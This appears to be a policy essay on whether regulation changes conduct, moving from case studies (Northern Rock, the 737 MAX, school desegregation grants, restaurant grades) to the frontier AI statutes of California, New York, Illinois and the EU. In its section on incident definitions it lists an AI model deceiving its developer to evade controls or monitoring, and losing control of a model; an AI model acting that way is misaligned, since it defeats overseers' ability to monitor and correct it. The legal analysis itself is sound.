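Before the financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) promoted *principles-based regulation*. The FSA had eleven broad principles, one of which required firms to organise their affairs responsibly and have adequate systems for managing risk. It still had thousands of pages of detailed rules, but it wanted to rely more on the principles and let senior managers decide how to meet them. International capital rules also allowed large banks to calculate some of their risks with their own models. Much of this looked like meta-regulation.

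Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, borrowed most of its money on wholesale markets. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace the money it had borrowed, and a month later depositors were queuing outside its branches. The FSA's internal review, published in March 2008, found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough about this weakness. The supervisors had allowed three years between full assessments and had not set the bank a programme for reducing its risks.

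Black had already described several paradoxes of the approach in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008). One is that broad principles can help a regulator and a firm build enough trust to discuss problems openly, but work well only if that trust already exists. In *Paradoxes and Failures* (2012), she argued that inherent tensions had impaired the techniques regulators used before the crisis, namely principles, reliance on firms' internal controls, risk-based supervision and market discipline. Supervisors who relied on a bank's own controls and on investors' judgement had few independent reasons for alarm when neither indicated a problem.

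The principles were not solely to blame. American financial law contained far more detailed rules, and large American banks failed too. Supervisors in both countries shared the widespread belief that markets had spread risk safely, and a longer rulebook would probably have reflected it.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's employees, who check designs for the agency while the manufacturer pays their salaries. This is sensible up to a point, because Boeing's engineers knew Boeing's aircraft better than anyone else.

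The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. During development, Boeing let the software move the horizontal tail about four times as far as first planned. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor readings activated the software, and 346 people died.

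An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in 2019 that FAA staff had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. In 2020, a US House committee also criticised conflicts of interest in the delegation scheme. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn about MCAS.

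The best argument for delegation is the firm's knowledge. In this case, some of its employees understood the change to MCAS, but their knowledge did not reach the officials who needed it.

### Was something missing?

Defenders of these designs can reply that neither case was a fair test. Ayres and Braithwaite never recommended persuasion alone. Their enforcement pyramid needs a credible threat of severe penalties at the top, and that threat is missing when a bank expects no serious consequences from its supervisor. Coglianese and Lazer wrote years before either failure that management-based regulation succeeds only if the government can detect and penalise firms that do not comply, and that officials need the technical capacity to judge a firm's plan.

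This defence is mostly fair, since the conditions were published beforehand. But a defender who finds a missing condition after every failure can explain any outcome, just as a follower of Luhmann can. Defenders can avoid this problem by stating in advance how many qualified staff an agency needs, what they must be able to see and which penalties they can impose, and then checking whether agencies that meet this standard do better.

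Critics can also object that delegation may use up the expertise it depends on. Engineers at an agency that no longer examines designs in detail have fewer chances to learn, and the best of them may prefer to work where the designing is done. The agency then has to delegate more because it knows less. Defenders can answer that the agency could keep doing a sample of the work itself, but this costs money, and agencies delegate partly to save money.

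All of these designs need information, independent expertise and a sanction that officials can use, and none makes up for the lack of another. Meat inspectors had access to every plant and its records but could not judge the plans. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, a threat no manufacturer could ignore, but its engineers did not know what to object to. The FSA knew how Northern Rock borrowed its money and had the legal power to intervene, but its supervisors did not press the bank on it. A legislature can create graduated penalties and a right to inspect records with a few clauses, but expertise takes years to build, and the agency has to compete for experts with the firms it regulates.

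## Where has law been shown to change what it aimed at?

To estimate what would have happened without a statute, researchers usually compare the people or firms it affected with others it missed or affected less, before and after it took effect. The groups may differ in ways nobody recorded, so it helps a great deal to choose by lottery whom the law affects, but legislators rarely do this.

### Money and Southern schools

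In 1954 the US Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Board of Education* that states could not segregate public schools by race, and a year later it told districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed". The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg reports in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that the share of Black children in the eleven Southern states who went to school with any white children rose from about 1.2 per cent in the 1963–64 school year to about 91 per cent in 1972–73.

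Rosenberg gave most of the credit to Congress. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade racial discrimination in any school district that took federal money. This was little threat to segregated districts at first, because the federal government gave schools little money, but in 1965 Congress created large grants for districts with poor children. Federal officials could then withhold money that school boards wanted. Simon (1992), in *"The Long Walk Home" to Politics*, criticises much else in Rosenberg's book but agrees that the figures make it hard to dispute that *Brown*'s direct effect was small.

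Other things changed in the same years as the grants, so timing alone cannot show what the grants did. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, and the Civil Rights Project's *Southern Schools* notes that the 1964 Act let the Justice Department sue even districts that were willing to give up federal money. *Paying for Progress* (Cascio, Gordon and colleagues, 2009) isolates the effect of the money by using the grant formula, which multiplied a district's number of poor children by half of what its state spent on each pupil. Two equally poor districts in different states could therefore lose different sums by staying segregated. For the school year 1966–67, the researchers compared the gap between poor and rich districts in high-spending states with the same gap in low-spending states.

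A district's desegregation counted as "token" if less than 2 per cent of its Black pupils were in schools with whites. For each extra $100 per pupil at stake (in 2007 dollars), the probability that a district had only token desegregation fell by more than 8 percentage points. The average district would have needed an estimated $1,200 per pupil to go beyond token desegregation, which was 72 per cent of what Southern districts spent per pupil in the early 1960s.

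The districts that responded mostly moved to between 2 and 6 per cent, about the minimum needed to get the money. The grants did not integrate schools on the scale that later court orders did. But districts with more money at stake were less likely to be under a court order through 1970, so the grants seem to have reduced the need for courts to intervene.

The estimate covers a single year, in which federal officials asked for little. It also assumes that nothing else, such as state politics, made rich and poor districts behave more differently in high-spending states. In Alabama, for example, Governor George Wallace offered to replace the grants lost by districts that defied the Act, but the result hardly changed when the researchers left Alabama out.

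Rosenberg's book was mainly about courts, and several critics objected that he had looked for the wrong kind of effect. One of them, the political scientist Michael McCann, stressed in *Reform Litigation on Trial* the indirect effects of litigation on people in a conflict, whom the law may both help and constrain. Briker, in the *Yale Law Journal*, lists some of these effects. Talk of rights can unite people around a common goal. Even a defeat in court can inspire a movement, and the threat of a lawsuit can get a stubborn opponent to negotiate, much as it did in Moore's dress trade. *Not So Hollow Hope* (2007) adds that most serious legal movements go to court partly to strengthen their position elsewhere.

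Rosenberg replies in *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes* that he had set out to write a book about such indirect effects and was surprised not to find them. He had looked at press coverage, opinion polls, debates in Congress and the reasons civil rights activists gave for joining the movement. He also sketches a history without *Brown*. In that history, the movement still pushes Congress to act, a school district is caught between a state law requiring segregation and a federal grant forbidding it, and the Supreme Court strikes down the state law in a minor case.

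Simon thinks the evidence on indirect effects is too thin for such confidence. Pollsters seldom asked Black Southerners what they thought, and a count of magazine articles cannot show how much a single front-page editorial mattered. Senators on both sides also brought up *Brown* in the debate on the 1964 Act. One supporter, Gordon Allott of Colorado, said that race relations might have stayed as they were without the decision. Simon adds that the Court had asked for little at first, so *Brown* was a poor test of what courts can do when they ask for more. Rosenberg answers that a stronger order would have met the same opposition, but nobody can verify this.

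The indirect effects therefore remain uncertain. The direct effects are much clearer, since many districts that had not desegregated after a decade of court judgments did so once officials could withhold money from them. Some of these gains were later lost. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the typical Black student in the South had no white schoolmates in 1954. By 1980, 40 per cent of the typical Black student's schoolmates there were white, but the share later fell to 29 per cent, after courts had begun to release districts from their orders. Changes in where families lived and in the makeup of the population probably contributed to the fall too.

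### A lottery for inspectors

California's workplace safety agency picked some of the establishments it inspected at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar establishments that were eligible but not picked. The inspected establishments had about 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower compensation costs. Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the team had found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firms' survival.

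Both groups were under the same safety rules, so the 9 per cent is the effect of an inspector's visit. The study cannot show what the rules achieve without inspections.

A recently inspected firm might also discourage its workers from claiming compensation, in which case part of the fall would reflect less reporting rather than fewer injuries. A sample of 818 establishments is too small to rule out modest harm to business, so "no detectable job loss" does not establish that no jobs were lost.

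The result has held up so far. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a larger trial by the same three researchers, of a federal programme for workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. They again found about 9 per cent fewer serious injuries, over the five years after an inspection. A second study by a different team would be more reassuring, but the agency, the firms and the period were different.

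Nine per cent is a modest effect for a visit from the state, but it is clearly steering in the ordinary sense.

### Plans and promises

Some American states require factories that use toxic chemicals to plan how to use less of them. Other states do not, which makes it easier to test the effect of this approach, known as management-based regulation. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants to study such laws in 14 states. She estimated that the laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent, but that the effect faded after about six years.

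One would expect this fading if planning works mainly by uncovering savings. A manager who reviews a paint line for the first time may find a solvent that the plant never needed. By the fourth review, she has found most of the easy savings, and the law gives her no reason to make expensive changes.

The study's main weakness is that plants report their own releases to the federal inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a later paper on the same kind of programme, explains that better monitoring may raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. If they can, a plant that used to understate its pollution has to report more, and a successful programme may look like a failure. Otherwise, a plant under pressure may simply report less. The states that passed planning laws may also have been states where voters and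 newspapers were already pressing factories to clean up.

The law required the plants Bennear studied to plan, but other firms volunteer to police themselves, some of them sincerely. In *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when such promises lead to better conduct at American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations, so a company that used the scheme was in effect promising to police itself.

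Facilities were more likely to keep this promise when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when the facilities had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Both findings fit Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, which depends on frequent contact and keeps the threat in the background. A third finding fits it less well. Facilities with a poor record of compliance, which most needed to change, were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

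Neither the promises nor the inspections in this study were assigned at random. Regulators choose where to send inspectors, and a company that volunteers may already have decided to improve, so the study is weaker evidence than the California lottery. However, a similar pattern has appeared in a very different setting. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) examined firms in China that held certificates from the standards body ISO. How far these firms followed the standard depended on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, what sanctions the firms expected, and their own capabilities.

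### Letter grades in restaurant windows

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began to give restaurants a hygiene grade of A, B or C to display at the entrance. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that inspection scores had risen by about 5 per cent. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score, but afterwards an A raised revenue by about 5 per cent. They also reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

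Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from Seattle to South Korea, introduced restaurant grades after the study appeared, and New York City set aside $3.2 million for its scheme. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited the finding on illness in 61 per cent of the debates they identified.

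Ho and his co-authors came to re-examine the study while designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades for Seattle and the surrounding county. They worked out that even a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions would be very hard to detect there. To see why a fall had been easier to detect in Los Angeles, they collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009, where the original study had used 1995 to 1999. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California in the years before the grades. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked around 1994 and were already falling when the grades were introduced.

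Ho and colleagues then ran a *placebo test*, which applies a method where it should find no effect. They used the original method on other Southern Californian counties, none of which had changed their restaurant grading, and found almost the same "effect" there. They also found a flaw in Jin and Leslie's statistical model, which used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison but assumed that these and foodborne illnesses followed the same trend in the rest of California. When Ho and colleagues relaxed this assumption, the effect of the grades disappeared.

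In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion, pointing out that admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California. They conceded that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, the comparison that matters most if the outbreak was regional. The grades may also have led restaurants in neighbouring counties to clean up, for instance because chains apply one standard across a region, but the data would look the same if the law had no benefit.

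The critics did not re-examine the other two findings, on scores and revenue, so the grades may well have changed what restaurants did. The scores still call for some caution, however. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study by Ho, covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project's summary of his results, inspectors inflated grades in San Diego and scored restaurants inconsistently in New York. An inspector may overlook a cracked tile if one more point would lose the restaurant its A.

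Later work suggests that disclosure does influence customers and restaurants. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project in San Francisco in which its researchers helped to put restaurant hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to higher-scoring ones. A special alert for the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that had received one alert became less likely to receive another. These findings do not show that fewer people fell ill.

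### Employers without the box

Many American job applications used to have a box that applicants had to tick if they had a criminal record. "Ban the box" laws bar employers from asking at that stage. One aim is to help Black men, who are more likely than others to have a record.

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested laws that bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect, varying whether the name sounded Black or white and whether the applicant had a record. Employers who asked about records were 63 per cent more likely to call back an applicant without one, so legislators were right that the question kept people out of work. But the racial gap grew at companies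 that had to remove the question. For every 100 callbacks to Black applicants, similar white applicants received 107 before the law and 143 afterwards.

The researchers think that employers who could no longer ask about criminal records guessed from race instead, and exaggerated the difference in conviction rates between races. Black applicants with no record could no longer show employers that they had none.

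The callback study did not measure hiring, and its fictitious applicants were all young men applying online in two places. Evidence from employment data is mixed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination*, the economist Jennifer Doleac found that Black and Hispanic men without college degrees became less likely to have a job after ban-the-box laws were introduced. Shoag and Veuger, however, concluded that the laws helped low-skilled African American workers and probably harmed women, who are less likely to have a record. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?* concludes from the research that people with records do gain, but that employers resort to stereotypes. It also notes that the National Employment Law Project has published a critique of these studies.

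In their brief, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, Agan and Starr call the policy counterproductive as a way to reduce racial disparity when used alone. They suggest that legislators might combine it with better enforcement against discrimination, or with larger tax credits for firms that hire people with records, and they do not call for its repeal.

### Apps that left the store

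The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires app developers to ask for permission before using people's data for purposes such as targeted advertising. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store around the time the regulation took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model of the market, the researchers calculated that the regulation reduced app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

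Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied within weeks that the paper had no control condition and lacked a key variable, so it probably overestimated the exits. They thought other changes in the Play Store might explain the exits better. This criticism is serious because, without a group of apps that the regulation did not affect, a researcher can date the exits but cannot easily separate the regulation's effect from that of anything else that happened that spring, including Google's decisions about which apps to keep. The estimate for consumers is even more uncertain because it depends on both the exits and the model.

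The regulation also did some of what its supporters wanted. *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by the NBER, the American research bureau that published the paper, reports that apps in Europe became less intrusive. Some exits may have served the law's purpose. Legislators would presumably not have minded losing a torch app that made its money by selling users' locations without asking them. Yet that app would add as much to a count of departed apps as a useful one whose developer could not afford a lawyer.

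### What the successful duties had in common

| Duty or promise | What officials could observe | What failure cost | Ability to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desegregate schools (1966) | Number of Black pupils in schools with whites | The federal grant | Good, since boards assigned pupils to schools | Movement to the required minimum |
| Keep workplaces safe | Conditions on the day of the visit | Fines and compensation | Usually good | About 9% fewer injuries after a visit |
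| Plan for toxic chemicals | The plan, and releases as plants reported them | Little, once a plan existed | Good where savings were easy to find | Lower reported releases for some years |
| Police oneself under the Clean Air Act | A lot where inspectors came often | Penalties, if inspectors found violations | Apparently poor at plants with bad records | Better conduct mainly under surveillance |
| Display hygiene grades | Inspection scores | Customers | Good | Higher scores, disputed effect on illness |
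| Remove the criminal record box | The form, but not the employer's reasons | A penalty for asking | Good | People with records probably gained, but the racial gap in callbacks grew |

Officials in the South could count pupils, and a school board that wanted its grant could change the count by September. Ban the box was just as easy to check, because anyone can see whether a form has a box on it. But the law regulated the form in order to change how employers chose, which no official could see. Employers obeyed the law and then made their decisions with the information they had left, without necessarily trying to evade anything.

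Inspection matters most where the duty is vague or where the firm measures its own performance. The California study is the cleanest evidence for this. Short and Toffel's results suggest that the same is true for firms that voluntarily promise to behave well.

Money worked both as a grant that a district could lose and as revenue that a restaurant could gain. The amount mattered. Judging by Cascio and colleagues' figure of $1,200 per pupil, a small grant would have moved few of the most reluctant districts, just as a small fine would not keep solvent out of a river. Rosenberg similarly thought a court judgment was likely to take effect if someone offered incentives to comply or could punish resistance, if a market could carry it out, or if officials already wanted the reform and could use the judgment as cover.

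People also have to be able to do what the law requires. Regulators may see that a factory is breaking its promises, but if the factory has no competent engineers, a heavier penalty will not provide them. Those who cannot comply may leave, as some app developers probably did.

This comparison is a reasonable guide but not a test, because the cases differ in many other ways that might explain the results. The choice of laws is also biased. Researchers need records of what people did, so they study laws that govern visible conduct and leave out laws whose effects nobody could observe, some of which may have worked very well.

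### When nothing happens

All these researchers studied outcomes they could count. Even a fairly safe state has thousands of workplace injuries every year. The effect of a law against catastrophes is harder to measure, because most years have no catastrophes whether the law works or not.

Suppose a certain kind of disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year, and a statute might halve this to 1 per cent. The chance of a decade without a disaster is about 82 per cent if the statute does nothing (0.98¹⁰) and about 90 per cent if it works (0.99¹⁰). Someone who initially thought the statute had a 50 per cent chance of working should raise that to only about 53 per cent after ten years without a disaster. It would take nearly 300 such years before the record was 20 times more likely under an effective statute than under a useless one.

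That person would learn more from a disaster, but still not much. The chance of at least one in the decade is 18 per cent if the law has no effect and 10 per cent if it does, so her confidence that the law has an effect should fall from one half to about one third. Legislators would almost certainly react more strongly than that.

Studies of restaurant grading face a milder form of the same problem. Foodborne illness is common, but a handful of outbreaks cause the vast majority of hospital admissions. Ho and colleagues found that this makes false positives likely over short periods, because an outbreak that happens to end around the time grading begins can make the law look successful. Even with hospital records for a whole state over a quarter of a century, designs that avoided false positives could not detect fairly large effects.

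The usual substitute is to measure something that happens more often and that people believe leads to the disaster, such as near misses, leaks or failed safety tests. This is much better than measuring nothing, but someone has to establish the connection. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and an independent panel under James Baker later found that the company had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. A drop in injuries such as slips on stairs was little evidence of whether a tower would overflow. Similarly, restaurants' scores improved under the Los Angeles grading system, but its effect on illness remains in dispute.

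Frontier AI adds two further difficulties. The statutes cover only a few companies, so a legislature that copied California and drew lots for inspections would learn little with only five firms to draw from. Developers also sell much the same models nearly everywhere, so almost no place can serve as a comparison. Researchers can still examine the earlier steps in the chain of effects, for instance by checking whether a company ran the tests it had promised before a release, or by asking an independent team to repeat some of them. They then have to rely on engineering argument and judgement to estimate how far those steps reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

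Side effects are easier to find in the data. If a statute delays products or drives companies away, economists will see it within a few quarters, as they did, or thought they did, with the apps. A catastrophe that the statute prevented will not appear in any dataset. An evaluator who counts only what she can measure may therefore conclude that a statute of this kind has only drawbacks, even if it prevented a disaster.

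## Which conduct of AI developers can the statutes reach?

Statutes on frontier AI mostly govern what a developer writes down, publishes and reports, and set few rules about how safe a model must be. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

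| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Whistleblower protection | In the statute | Not in the statute | In the statute | In a separate directive |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
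| Who enforces | Attorney general | Financial services department and attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximum fines were ten times higher before the amendment, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. The amendment also adopted California's revenue threshold for large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in these states as in the rest of the country.

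Federal law could still displace these state statutes. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges. California and New York also let state offices designate an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, and a developer that follows that rule then satisfies the state one.

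### A framework and a duty to follow it

The three state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must also "implement" and "comply with" its framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a risk, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models.

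This is management-based regulation that requires developers to make a plan and carry it out, but the statute sets no minimum for the plan. Suppose one company promises that two outside teams will test every new model for four weeks, and another promises "appropriate testing". Each then has three of its own engineers test a model over a weekend. The first company has clearly broken the law, but the attorney general would struggle to show that the second has. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is slightly stricter, because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten matters, but it does not set a minimum either.

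A developer can also change its promise. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, so the public may learn of it only after the developer has begun to follow the new version.

The duty to comply with a framework goes further than the duty to publish it, because it reaches the company's conduct and through that perhaps the model. Compliance is also harder to verify. Anyone can check whether a framework is on the company's website, but usually only insiders can tell whether the engineers follow it. SB 53 partly makes up for this by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. A company that has skipped tests required by its framework must then stay silent, admit it or break this second rule too. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith,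 which protects honest mistakes but also gives companies grounds to contest an alleged violation.

The AI Act goes further because it covers the risk itself and not just the company's promises about it. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and "assess and mitigate" the risks that the Act calls systemic. But the Act does not state how much mitigation is enough, and it leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice and to technical standards.

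### Disclosure on the day of release

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new model. Most of the required items are simple, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far they involved outside evaluators. Developers can include the report in the *system card*, a technical document that many already publish with a new model.

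A developer may publish the report at the same time as the model, so critics have no guaranteed time to read it before the release. Nobody outside the company has to approve the release. A company that reports poor results from its own tests and releases the model anyway has met the disclosure duty, although it may have broken its framework.

Disclosure therefore changes conduct mainly if the company expects readers to react. The restaurant grades in Los Angeles improved hygiene scores in this way, but diners who chose an A over a C were protecting their own health. A firm that buys a model to write software bears very little of the risk that somebody else will use the model to make a biological weapon, so it has less reason to switch to another developer. Researchers, journalists and insurers may react more strongly.

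A missing report is much easier to spot than an awkward result omitted from a summary, particularly because developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so investigators could still ask for it.

Developers need no transparency report for models they use only internally. Large developers instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while in New York the responsible office has to agree to it. The public cannot observe a breach of this duty.

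### What counts as an incident

California and New York define four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer or user loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

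Under the first definition, if a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a company's best model and nobody has yet come to harm, neither statute seems to require the company to report the theft. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in its own right, and its signatories promise to report such a theft within five days. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

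The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start no later than when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer there gains less by investigating slowly. Illinois developers have 72 hours to report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

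Reporting happens after something has gone wrong, but it can still prevent the next accident if officials pass on what they learn. Deaths are hard to hide, although people may not realise that a model contributed to them. The fourth kind of incident may leave no trace outside the company's logs, and the engineer who reads them may be the only person who could report it.

### Employees who know

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish "covered employees" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the statute, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their complaint.

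The rules of proof favour the employee. She must show that her disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating until the case is decided, and to pay her lawyer if she wins.

When a statute protects whistleblowers, employees can credibly threaten to call in the state, as insiders could in Moore's dress trade. They can give officials information about the company's conduct and the properties of its models that officials cannot observe themselves. An employee can usually tell when the company breaches the protection, because she is the one it retaliates against.

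Covered employees, however, are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who notices that someone has switched off the monitoring has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The listed recipients do not include journalists. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that New York left out both whistleblower protection and outside audits. Illinois included both.

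### Who checks the checker?

Illinois is the first state to require audits. Developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duty begins in January 2028. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the state agency and the attorney general also receive the audit.

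An audit can show whether a company's conduct matches its framework, which outsiders cannot easily observe for themselves. It would catch a company that promised four weeks of testing and tested for only a weekend. It would do less about a company that promised "appropriate testing", because the auditor measures compliance with the framework, not its quality, a difficulty that inspectors in American meat plants also had.

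According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*, an earlier draft of the bill would also have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted version dropped the requirement. In September 2026 the state instead passed two laws about AI auditors.

The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) directs California's Government Operations Agency to work out by January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider applicants' technical expertise and their independence from the companies they assess. Developers don't have to hire these organizations. AB 1405 is stricter about who may do the work. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct certain AI audits without registering with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Registered auditors must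 meet independence standards and may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it.

Illinois will require its first audits about a year before California's register of auditors has to be open. Auditors are also hard to make independent while the companies they audit pay them. SB 813 allows verification organisations to charge market rates as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This bars a company from paying more for a favourable result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to give one.

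### What officials can demand

Under California's SB 53, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review those from developers and publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The statute covers so few companies that readers may be able to guess which company did what, unless the summary is very vague. The statute does not let the office enter a company or test a model. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and he or she would have to rely on general powers of investigation.

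New York is building something closer to a regulator. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* describes a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office will administer the Act and enforce some of its provisions. Large developers must file disclosure statements and, according to BillTrack50 (2026), pay assessments that cover the office's costs. Management-based regulation often lacks officials who can judge what companies send them. The fees could help the office hire such people, though an engineer might still earn several times as much at a developer.

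The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, has the widest powers. It can demand documents, evaluate models directly, and require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. State officials mostly see what the developer has written about its model. When a developer has a duty to answer questions, the regulator can always observe a refusal but may not notice an incomplete answer.

### Ten minutes of revenue

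In a common economic model of deterrence, a company that cares only about money obeys a rule if the probability of a sanction multiplied by its size exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about ten and a half minutes of revenue. The $3 million maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois is about half an hour of revenue. An EU fine of 3 per cent of yearly revenue would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

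Suppose this developer has promised four weeks of outside testing, but would earn an extra $40 million by skipping the tests and releasing its model earlier. A single $1 million penalty would not stop it, even if the attorney general were certain to find out. The state would have to prove 40 violations to cancel out the gain. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so lawyers could dispute whether four missing weeks of testing are one violation or 28, one for each day. The EU's maximum fine outweighs the gain once the chance of paying it exceeds about 2.7 per cent ($40 million ÷ $1.5 billion). But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and if the likely fine were a tenth of it, the chance would have to exceed about 27 per cent.

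For other duties, the state penalties are large enough to make compliance worthwhile. If writing a transparency report costs $100,000 in staff time, a $1 million penalty makes it worth writing when the chance of a sanction is above 10 per cent. The chance is probably much higher, because everybody can see that the report is missing. The fines in the state laws are therefore a strong incentive where compliance is cheap and visible, but a weak one for careful testing, which is expensive and hidden from public view.

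Smaller frontier developers might not face these fines. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but its penalty clause names only large ones.

The comparison also leaves out several things that a company's managers would consider, including reputation. If a lawsuit by the attorney general drives away customers who account for a thousandth of yearly revenue, the developer loses $50 million, fifty times the maximum fine. But it may also lose customers by reporting an incident that a competitor would have kept quiet about, so concern for reputation does not always favour compliance.

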